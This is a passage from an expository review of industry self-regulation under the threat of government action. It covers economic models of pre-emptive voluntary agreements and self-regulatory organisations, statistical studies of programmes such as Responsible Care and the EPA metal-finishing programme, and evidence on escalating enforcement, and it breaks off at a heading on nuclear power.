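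Maxwell and colleagues point out that firms facing a threatened law deter their opponents by making them better off. Both sides can gain because neither has to pay for a political fight. By contrast, companies usually keep rivals out of a market by preparing to hurt them, for example by building spare capacity for a price war.

How much the public gets depends on how much it costs to organize. If organizing cost 30 instead of 45, the industry would have to provide 75 of benefit to prevent it. If it cost 55, 12.5 would be enough. Below a cost of 28, preventing the campaign would cost the industry more than it expects to lose from the law, so it would not try. An industry can therefore save money on precautions by making opposition more expensive, for instance by keeping information from campaigners. Firms also need to satisfy only the people who might organize. If most of the harm falls on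 foreigners or on people not yet born, a small concession to local campaigners may be enough.

The example also requires the voluntary action to last. A filter built into a chimney is hard to remove, but a company can quickly rewrite an internal policy. Campaigners who stand down because of a policy risk the company reversing it later, just as a regulator who drops a bill in exchange for a promise risks the company breaking it.

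Firms can also use financial disclosure to forestall a law. Suijs et al. (2019) modelled firms that choose how much to tell investors under a threat of regulation. For investments with a low chance of success, the firms reveal just enough that the remaining benefit of a disclosure law would only cover its cost. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly advised the hedge fund industry that "for a few dollars more" it could protect itself from unwelcome intervention.

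### A private enforcer with a government behind it

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a standing body, such as a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. A broker invests a customer's money and knows how the investment turned out, but the customer does not. The broker can falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. He will be honest if he fears an investigation, or if the customer pays him a large enough bonus for reporting a good result. The less often anyone investigates, the larger the bonus must be.

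Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, chose numerical values for the model to test it in a laboratory experiment. In their main version, an investment returns 200 with 25 percent probability and 20 otherwise, so a broker who lies about a good result gains 180. If an investigator catches him, he loses everything. He is risk-averse and values money in proportion to its square root. If investigators check a share p of poor reports, he prefers honesty when the bonus b satisfies √b ≥ (1 − p)√180, so the smallest sufficient bonus is 180(1 − p)². This is about 83 if investigators check 32 percent of poor reports and about 20 if they check 67 percent.

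An SRO that serves its members and has no government behind it chooses the 32 percent, because its members keep the bonuses. If it went lower, too many customers would take their money elsewhere. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives the brokers market power even though they compete with one another. Lax enforcement raises what every customer pays without the brokers having to agree on a price.

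A government that cares about customers would choose a rate of 67 percent, even though its investigations cost 40 each and the SRO's cost 10. The SRO sets its rate first. The government sees that rate and can add more investigations. Customers then decide whether to invest, and they pay for all the investigations. Each cell in the table lists the brokers' payoff first and the customers' second.

| | Government adds none | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
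|---|---|---|---|
| SRO checks none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO checks 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO checks 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

The brokers do best, getting 17, when the SRO checks 32 percent and the government does nothing. But the government would respond to that rate by adding another 32 percent, because customers then get 9 instead of 7, and this would leave the brokers with 10. If the SRO checked nobody, the government would add 67 percent and the brokers would get 8. If the SRO checks 67 percent, the government adds nothing and the brokers get 11, so the SRO chooses 67 percent. DeMarzo and colleagues show more generally that an SRO under this threat enforces just enough to pre-empt the government.

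In this outcome the government never investigates anyone, but its threat raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 13. A count of investigations would therefore miss the government's effect. Some of the unused "big guns" that Ayres and Braithwaite describe may also work through threat alone.

Van Koten and Ortmann had volunteers in Prague play the game for ten rounds. By the last few rounds, between 50 and 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. People in the government's role nearly always picked their best reply, but those playing the SRO, who had to think a step ahead, made more mistakes. The players read their payoffs from a table or diagram and the instructions did not mention regulation, so the experiment tested whether people can work out the game and is only slight evidence about real trade bodies. Van Koten and Ortmann disagree, arguing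 that the payoffs reflect how an SRO and a government would see their situation.

In another version, with a better chance of a high return, the SRO could get away with the lower rate of checks because the government could choose only no checks, a low rate or a high rate. A government able to pick any rate would have topped up the SRO's checks to the level it wanted, and the SRO would have done better to set the higher rate itself. Van Koten and Ortmann treat this as a side effect of simplifying the game, but real governments often have few options too, which is another argument for the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid.

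The pre-emption result assumes that the government can see how strictly the SRO enforces before it acts. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, dropped this assumption. An SRO could then announce that it checks 67 percent of poor reports but check only 32 percent, which would give the brokers a payoff of 17 instead of 11 if the government believed it. The government knows this, so it ignores the announcement and investigates at the high rate itself. The SRO's best response is to check no reports. Brokers end up with 8 and customers with 6, both worse off than if the government could trust the SRO. In Van Koten's experiment, where participants chose without seeing each other's choices, 75 to 85 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome by the last few rounds.

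His remedy is for the government to check that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't. That is much less work than investigating every broker. Van Koten notes in a later version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), that the Securities and Exchange Commission also oversees brokers directly, and that some critics think its supervision has made FINRA bureaucratic and inflexible.

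### Buying off a better law

The same threat that produces self-regulation can let an industry avoid a stronger law by offering a weaker deal. In the earlier example, the law was worth 150 to the public and had a 10 percent chance of passing, so the public could expect 15 from waiting. A regulator who accepts a deal worth 18 improves on that, but whether the deal was wise depends on whether the chance of passage could have been raised. If another year of campaigning would have raised it to 40 percent, the public could have held out for at least 60. By settling early, it lost at least 42, minus the cost of the campaign.

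The industry has the opposite interest. If lobbying cuts the chance of the law from 40 percent to 10 percent, the cost of a deal falls from between 30 and 40 to between 7.5 and 10. Even in the least favourable case, the industry would gain by spending up to 20 on lobbying. It could then sign a modest agreement and describe it as responsible leadership. European industries have avoided several laws by making voluntary agreements, but no one can tell from the agreements alone how strong the abandoned laws would have been or how likely they were to pass.

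*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby whose competition to influence the legislature determines the chance of a law. An agreement that improves welfare still emerges, which is somewhat reassuring in theory. But such an agreement can be better than what a heavily lobbied legislature would do and still fall far short of the law the public would have got without the lobbying.

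Some voluntary programs appear after the threat of a law has already failed. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considers programs in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Lyon argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax, rather than a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation, as earlier economists had thought. Such a program would probably achieve little, but its poor results would not show that self-regulation fails under a real threat.

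### Five tests of a credible threat

The models represent the government's threat as the probability of a law, such as 40 percent. For a real government, that probability depends on five things.

1. Legal power. Someone must be able to impose the rule or the penalty. An agency that already has the power is more threatening than one that would first need a new statute, and a power to punish one firm deals with free riding better than a power to regulate the whole industry.

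2. Information and staff. The government must be able to find out what firms are doing, and whether their industry body enforces its own rules. If it can't, an SRO gains by announcing strict checks and carrying out lax ones.

3. Willingness. Officials must want to use the power when the time comes, even if the industry is popular or important to the economy. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat works only because the government wants more investigation than the SRO would choose for itself.

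4. Speed. The response must come soon enough to matter to the firm. A two-year delay raised the required chance of a law from 30 percent to 47 percent in the example above, and for a catastrophic risk the response may have to come before the firm acts at all.

5. Penalties large enough against the gain. The penalty has to outweigh what the firm saves, after allowing for the chance of escaping it. If skipping a precaution saves 30, and the government notices half of all breaches and punishes half of those it notices, the penalty must be more than 120.

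## Statistical studies of firms that joined voluntary programs

The economic models predict that a firm will often break a costly promise if nobody can punish it. Researchers have tested this mostly with pollution data, because American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare factories whose owners joined a voluntary program with factories whose owners did not. Much of the research concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association set up in 1989.

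### A program without penalties

Responsible Care followed an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

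Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the association was also expecting stricter regulation. Nash reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations and observed that they have emerged only in industries that citizens and government consider untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. This supports the looser claim that industries set up safety bodies under outside pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure has to come from a government.

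Every company in the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programs and employ certain specialists, but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

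The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, often limits the penalties a trade association can impose.

### Selection bias

Comparing members of a voluntary program with other firms can make a helpful program look harmful. Suppose members cut their pollution by 2 percent a year and other firms cut theirs by 4 percent. The program may have made its members complacent, or the firms that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut and wanted advice. If they would have managed only 1 percent without the program, it doubled their progress.

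Selection bias arises because firms choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute. The bias can run in either direction. A program that attracts the most conscientious firms will look effective even if it does nothing. Adverse selection, in which a program attracts poor performers, can make it look less effective than it is.

King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions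 were above or below that level.

The companies that joined tended to be bigger, better known and more specialised in chemicals. (King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students which names and brands they recognised.) Such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members were also dirtier than similar non-members, as adverse selection predicts. This did not get worse with time, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left. They warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

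Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in the same line of business. This comparison allowed for firm size, initial pollution level and several other characteristics, but the firms may have differed in ways that nobody measured. King and Lenox therefore also used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time and so removes any permanent difference between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

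The fixed-effects result also has a weakness, because it depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox conclude that Responsible Care probably did not make its members improve faster, and they are cautious about saying that it slowed their improvement.

Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

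These findings are about results. They reveal little about compliance, because a company could have followed every code and polluted as much as before.

### Higher pollution and fewer accidents

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership in a voluntary program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of decline.

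They used instrumental variables to deal with selection bias. An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the pollution under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with the chemical company Dow. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the program's codes becomes cheaper, so the company is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the program for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Using only this kind of variation in membership removes the effect of any special features of the Louisiana plant that might have led Dow to join.

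The method fails if events in New Jersey affect pollution in Louisiana other than through the company's decision to join. Dow might apply what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants, but that would make the program look better than it was, so it can't explain why members polluted more. More worryingly, Dow might respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, which would raise pollution there whether or not the company had joined. For firms with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

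The size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and only some versions of its analysis showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. There is stronger evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the data in King and Lenox's earlier study, which estimated plants' past size partly from each plant's reported change in output. Plants reported this figure inconsistently, so one whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real effects, and could be one reason King and Lenox found nothing significant with fixed effects.

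To explain why a safety program would make its members pollute more, King and Lenox suggest that membership works as informal insurance. A company that has had an accident or faces a lawsuit can show that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders who can't see how each plant performs may assume that all members act equally responsibly. If this reduces the pressure on a company, the company can spend less on controlling pollution.

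The program seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join without directly affecting accidents at its plants. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mainly harm strangers. A private code may therefore need less enforcement where a lapse harms the company itself.

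None of these studies directly tests the effect of a government threat. Federal pollution law applied to both members and non-members, and a new law would probably have affected both. No public or private authority was willing to punish a Responsible Care member for breaking the program's codes. The program's pollution record shows that a voluntary code can fail even in an industry the government already regulates, but not whether the codes would have worked better if a regulator had enforced them.

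### Outside auditors

The association overhauled the program in 2002. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a vice president of the program answered the criticism by saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, independent auditors had to certify each member's system, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

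Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. If the association had hoped to prevent new rules, it mostly failed. The new rules also make the program harder to evaluate, because they required non-members to do much of what members had promised, leaving less for membership to add.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period. If members' emissions fell by 10 tons after certification began and other plants' emissions fell by 8, the method would attribute a 2-ton reduction to certification. This removes the effects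 of permanent differences between the two groups and of trends that affect both equally. The method can still mislead if something other than certification affected only the members at about the same time.

On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and also found no significant average effect.

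The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals. They did not enforce a limit on emissions, so a company with such a system could pass even if its goals were modest. Certification probably made it harder for companies to ignore the program's procedures altogether, but it did not give the association a reason to punish weak results.

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He added that they need clear and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. Responsible Care had added such checks, but Vidovic and colleagues found no accompanying improvement in emissions.

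Outside audits have a better record in some other programs. Factories can be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of it the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, and both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. A study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions. If the favourable studies are right, private auditing can sometimes improve results without a government agency checking the auditors. However, plants seek this certification individually, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on all its members, including those that would not have volunteered.

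Responsible Care still requires audits. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. The figure covers only members, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from the program.

### A threatened rule in metal finishing

A study of metal finishing comes closer to measuring a government threat. Metal finishers coat and polish metal parts, often in small workshops, and their waste can contain toxic metals and solvents. In 1995 the EPA proposed a wastewater rule that would have covered them. At the end of 1997 it launched the voluntary Strategic Goals Program with the industry's trade groups. Members promised, among other things, to halve their water use and cut releases of organic chemicals by 90 percent by 2002. In return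 they got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to do the paperwork.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, examined 199 metal-finishing plants, 65 of which had joined the voluntary program. Two of the three authors worked at the EPA. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7 percent at members' plants and by 56 percent at other plants. A few very dirty plants outside the program accounted for much of the difference. These plants still had many cheap reductions to make, while members had started with lower average emissions.

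To allow for selection, Brouhle and colleagues first estimated each plant's likelihood of joining from its location, size, trade-group membership and other characteristics. They then used this predicted likelihood, instead of actual membership, to explain changes in emissions. Over the whole period, the program had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

The threatened rule was associated with large reductions in emissions among both members and non-members. Brouhle and colleagues measured each plant's exposure to the threat by the share of its air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. By their main estimate, a plant whose share fell by ten percentage points emitted about 27 percent less than a similar plant whose share had not changed. They take this as evidence that plants were making themselves less vulnerable to the rule.

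This measure of the threat has a problem because it comes from the same emissions that the study is meant to explain. Suppose a plant emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, then halves the covered ones for any reason. Its total falls from 100 pounds to 75, and the covered share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. Both figures would fall even if the owner did not know about the rule. The result shows that changes in the covered chemicals drove much of the change in total emissions, as one would expect if the threat worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the threat caused those changes.

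Brouhle and colleagues measured exposure to the threat before the program began, so the study's evidence on joining avoids this problem. In a sample of 166 plants, those with more of their emissions under threat of regulation were more likely to join, but this effect was not statistically significant in the full sample. Plants in states with stricter environmental regulation were also more likely to join. People involved in the negotiations named the threatened rule as one reason they could agree on the program. These findings give some support to the claim that a government threat helps create voluntary programs and attract members.

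In the program's first few years, members reduced their emissions less than other plants did, although only one of two measures showed this clearly. After 1999–2000, members reduced their emissions more than other plants did. The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001, so members may have worked harder as the threat grew. They had also had more time to use the program's technical advice and install new equipment, and the study can't separate these explanations.

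In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule after finding that the rule would force about half of the industry's job shops to close. If the threat did reduce pollution, it was because firms expected to face a rule that never applied to them. A later threat to the same industry might be less convincing.

### Other measures of pressure

Another way to measure the government threat is by the strength of local environmental groups. Maxwell and his co-authors modelled firms as restraining themselves to keep campaigners out of politics. When they tested the model, according to Brouhle and colleagues, they found that firms reduced toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The model predicts this because such groups can organise more easily there. But those states may also have greener customers and stricter officials.

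Two American climate programs achieved little. In the Climate Challenge program, electric utilities made voluntary commitments on greenhouse gases. Welch and co-authors, in a study that Brouhle and colleagues cite, found that participants did no better than other utilities and may have done worse. Participants in Climate Wise used less fuel, but only in the early years. The metal finishers, by contrast, improved late, so a program's apparent success can depend heavily on when researchers measure it.

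Researchers also disagree about individual programs, such as the EPA's 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of selected toxic chemicals in the early 1990s. Some credit it with real reductions. Others found little or no effect after accounting for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and for reductions that companies had made before joining. A program without penalties may work, but its own reported results are poor evidence that it did.

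### Surveillance without an explicit threat

The EPA's self-policing policy reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) mainly studied compliance, asking which of the facilities that committed to policing themselves followed through.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators monitored them heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel think that a threat can undermine people's own wish to obey the law, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's story of the boss and the flower money.

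Selection could also explain part of the result. Managers who commit without a threat probably wanted to do so anyway, while those who sign under threat may only want to get rid of the inspector. Regulators may also reserve explicit threats for the facilities they trust least. Researchers can control for past violations, but inspectors often know things about a plant that its official record does not show. Estimates of the effect of surveillance have a similar problem because regulators choose whom to watch, though assigning inspections at random would remove it.

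Even if the effect of explicit threats is real, that does not mean governments should give up their power to punish. Surveillance matters to a firm partly because an inspector who finds a violation can act on it. The finding is more a warning about how officials first approach a firm, and it is consistent with the advice to start at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on firms' existing good intentions but cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

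## Surveys, field studies and experiments on escalating enforcement

The main claim behind the enforcement pyramid is that a regulator will get more compliance by starting gently and getting tougher only with firms that resist. This claim is about firms that already have legal duties, so studies of voluntary programs can't show whether it is true. A direct test would compare firms treated this way with similar firms whose regulator was always gentle or always tough. Most researchers have tested only part of the claim, such as whether inspections make workplaces safer or whether firms resent a strict regulator.

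### Random inspections

The firmest evidence concerns inspections, because California's workplace safety regulator picks some of the workplaces it inspects at random, which avoids selection bias. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

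Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margins of error are wide, so the true reductions could be as small as about 2 percent for injuries and 8 percent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections cost firms jobs or sales, hurt their credit ratings or made them more likely to close.

In California, the cost of injuries fell by a larger percentage than their number, which suggests that workplaces became safer. If employers who feared inspectors had just recorded fewer injuries, the number would have fallen by more than the cost, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide.

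The study measures results and not just compliance, which is unusual in this field. But it compares inspection with no inspection, so it can't show how an inspector should respond to a violation. It also can't separate the effect of an inspector's advice from the effect of the fines that might follow.

### Combining several methods

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) conducted a meta-analysis of research on deterring corporate crime, putting the results of separate studies on a common scale and combining them. They sorted 80 results from 58 studies into four groups: laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of methods.

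In a review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, regulatory policy was the only single method that significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of methods had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare this to responsive regulation, and Braithwaite lists the review on his website as evidence that his theory works.

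The review supports combining methods but offers much less support for using them in a particular order. A regulator that advised, inspected and fined every firm from the first day would be combining methods without escalating. In his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) finds the review's conclusions credible but accepts that how to combine punishment with persuasion is still a question for research.

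He also acknowledges that the available data have considerable limitations, and notes that good studies by government agencies often don't reach academic journals. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which keeps a database of research reviews, has "low" confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

*Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) comes closer to testing escalation. It describes officials who worked closely with businesses that had evaded or stolen sales tax, and delayed harsher measures for those that cooperated. The study reports that this approach improved enforcement. But it was a quasi-experiment, so businesses were not randomly assigned to the approach, and other differences between them could explain some of the improvement. Delaying harsher measures is also less risky with tax, because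 a government can still collect the money after a firm gives in.

### Whether regulators really play tit-for-tat

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces the country's competition and consumer laws, was openly committed to the enforcement pyramid around the turn of the century. This made the firms it regulated a good group in which to study tit-for-tat. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used a survey of large Australian firms to find out how the commission had reacted to firms' behaviour during investigations, and how the firms had reacted in turn.

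Researchers tested two versions of the theory. In one, the regulator plays tit-for-tat. The other draws on restorative justice, which tries to get offenders to accept responsibility and repair the harm.

Nielsen and Parker found little sign that the commission used tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms changed their behaviour as the theory predicts, but none that their attitudes changed. The restorative approach improved attitudes but not behaviour.

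It is a problem for a theory that offers practical guidance if firms could hardly detect the strategy in a regulator that had adopted it. The finding doesn't refute the theory, though, because a strategy that a regulator hardly uses can't have much effect. One likely reason firms saw so little of the strategy is that tit-for-tat depends on repeated dealings, and the commission did not deal with the same firms repeatedly, as a mine inspector does. The survey also recorded only what firms noticed, so it may have missed some escalation and forgiveness.

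### Fear and fairness

*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) uses the same survey to examine in more detail how firms respond to a regulator they fear. Parker and Nielsen sent it to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, including 273 that had been targets of the commission's enforcement, and 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005. Allan Fels, the commission's combative chairman, had recently retired. He had used the media heavily to publicise cases, and leading executives had accused him of acting unfairly.

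Parker and Nielsen asked firms how likely and severe they thought the commission's enforcement was, how well it chose its priorities, and how fair, helpful and open-minded it was. They sorted 898 firms into three groups by their answers and compared the groups' attitudes and procedures for obeying the law. The table compares the other two groups with the firms that saw the commission as threatening, after allowing for differences in size, resources, management and past dealings with the commission.

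| How firms saw the commission | Share of firms | Compliance procedures | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 46% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fair but unthreatening | 35% | Weaker | No significant difference |
| Both tough and fair | 19% | No significant difference | Better |

Parker and Nielsen conclude that firms' procedures and attitudes both improve when they see the regulator as tough and fair. Their results on procedures support a narrower conclusion, because firms that saw the commission as tough and fair had no better procedures than firms that merely found it threatening. It seems that toughness affects firms' procedures and that fairness mainly affects their attitudes.

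Even the effect of toughness is uncertain, because a firm's procedures could shape its opinion of the commission rather than result from it. A firm with a large compliance department may know more about the commission's powers and so take them more seriously. Firms also described their own procedures, and a firm with good procedures can still break the law.

Opinions of the commission alone accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in compliance procedures. Adding the firm's size, resources, management and past dealings with the commission raised this to 36 percent, and resources mattered most. A regulator's reputation may therefore matter less than whether a firm can afford to hire people to check what it is doing.

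Fairness may also matter more to managers who have met the regulator. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues used a factorial survey, in which people respond to invented situations whose details the researchers vary. Fair procedures and the law's legitimacy made a difference only when managers had direct contact with regulators. This fits Braithwaite's emphasis on personal encounters between inspectors and managers, though people may not act in a real case as they say they would in an invented one.

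### The compliance trap

A regulator can move up the enforcement pyramid skilfully and still fail if politicians don't support it. The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker (2006) reached this conclusion in *The “Compliance” Trap* after studying how the same commission pursued cartels, in which rival companies secretly fix prices or divide up customers. She drew on 83 interviews with the commission's staff, business people and lawyers, and focused on four cases that the people involved considered great successes.

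The fines in these cases were too small to deter anyone who weighed costs against benefits. A cartel of transformer makers had made more than twice what it paid in penalties, and a fire protection cartel had made more than fifty times what it paid. Much larger fines would have bankrupted some of the smaller firms. Parker, following earlier writers, calls this problem the deterrence trap.

The commission escaped it by also publicising cases, pursuing individual managers as well as companies, and making firms set up compliance programs that outsiders would audit. These pressures could persuade a company to settle when the fine alone would not have.

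The freight company TNT, for example, settled its case in a single afternoon for 6 million Australian dollars, after the commission had first asked for 23 million. A person who knew the company's side said that weekly newspaper stories may have done more than the cost of litigation to make it settle, and that having its managers distracted hurt it far more than the legal bills.

TNT then publicly denied any guilt. Like many other companies, it regarded a settlement as a commercial decision, while the commission wanted an admission of wrongdoing. Robert Wilson, who ran one of the transformer companies, knew he was breaking the law but said he did it to save jobs. He cooperated from the first day, but the commission's chairman still told reporters that the cartel had raised everyone's electricity prices. The commission had presented no evidence of this in court, and it was campaigning for prison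 sentences for people who took part in cartels.

Businesses complained to ministers about the commission's methods. The government did not reappoint a deputy chairman known for vigorous enforcement, and it gave Fels a final term of three years and eight months instead of the usual five. His successor was more acceptable to business. Parker calls the regulator's dilemma the compliance trap. If a regulator treats an offence as morally serious and society doesn't, the political reaction weakens the regulator. If it is lenient to avoid that reaction, it changes very little. Only politicians and the public can free the regulator from this trap, by supporting the law it enforces.

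Lobbying can therefore weaken a regulator that already has its powers as well as a threatened law, and companies have the most reason to complain about a regulator when it is starting to succeed.

The political half of Parker's argument has better support than her claim that tough enforcement weakens firms' willingness to obey. Evidence for that claim came partly from lawyers describing their clients' resentment. But in the later survey, firms that thought enforcement likely and severe felt a stronger duty to obey the law, and firms that had dealt with the commission mostly said their opinion of it had improved. Firms with recent dealings were also more inclined to look for loopholes and resist the commission, so the survey is inconclusive. Parker also cites research, including a study of nursing homes by Valerie Braithwaite and colleagues, suggesting that businesses comply less in the long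 run if they think a regulator is unfair.

A defender of the pyramid could answer that the commission often skipped the persuasion at its base. Lawyers complained that it began investigations with legal demands for documents or unannounced visits, without first trying a friendly request. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that under the theory, punishment seems more legitimate if persuasion comes first. But a friendlier start might not have helped much, because many business people did not accept that cartels deserved moral condemnation. A surprise visit can also be necessary if a firm might destroy evidence.

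Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, develops a similar point into a general hypothesis. Drawing on earlier theory and ethnographic studies, he argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where law and local morality agree. People must support the rule, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how the law defines guilt. Suppose an inspector lawfully fines a farmer for a chemical spill that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The farmer's neighbours may think he did nothing wrong, and a second, larger fine may only turn more of them against the inspector.

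In his subtitle, he calls for a "Hippocratic principle" of regulation, alluding to the doctor's duty to do no harm. He proposes an explanation in the article but does not test it, though the Australian cartel cases fit it well.

### The top of the pyramid

Researchers have often tested the lower levels of the pyramid but almost never the top. Regulators inspect, advise and warn many firms each year, which gives researchers plenty of cases to compare. They rarely close a firm or take away its licence, and when they do, it is usually one of the worst offenders, from whose later conduct researchers can learn little about other firms. In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, participants playing regulators and brokers did respond to a threat that nobody carried out, but this was a game with small stakes.

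Research on prison sentences for cartel conduct offers some evidence about whether severe penalties deter. The threat of prison works only if business people know about the law, expect to be caught and decide that breaking it isn't worth the risk. Parker (2013), in *The War on Cartels and the Social Meaning of Deterrence*, questions whether these conditions hold, using a survey of randomly chosen Australian business people and interviews with 25 people who had taken part in cartels. Beaton-Wells and Parker, in *Justifying criminal sanctions for cartel conduct*, call the empirical case for criminal penalties "thin" and say that their Australian research raises serious doubts about claims that such penalties deter.

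In the survey of large Australian firms, those that feared enforcement had better compliance procedures. This doesn't establish that severe penalties work, because the measure of fear combined the size of the penalties with the commission's resources and its ability to detect violations. Firms may have been responding mainly to the chance of getting caught. A better test would follow similar firms before and after a legislature gives their regulator the power to close them, while the number of inspections stays the same.

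## Case histories of industry bodies and the governments behind them

Regulators close firms so rarely that the effect of threatening closure is hard to measure with statistics. Case histories can help because they follow one industry for years and show who knew about a problem, who threatened whom and who finally acted. American nuclear power, American stockbroking and several European manufacturing industries have all regulated themselves under governments that differed greatly in how closely they watched and what powers they had.

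### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

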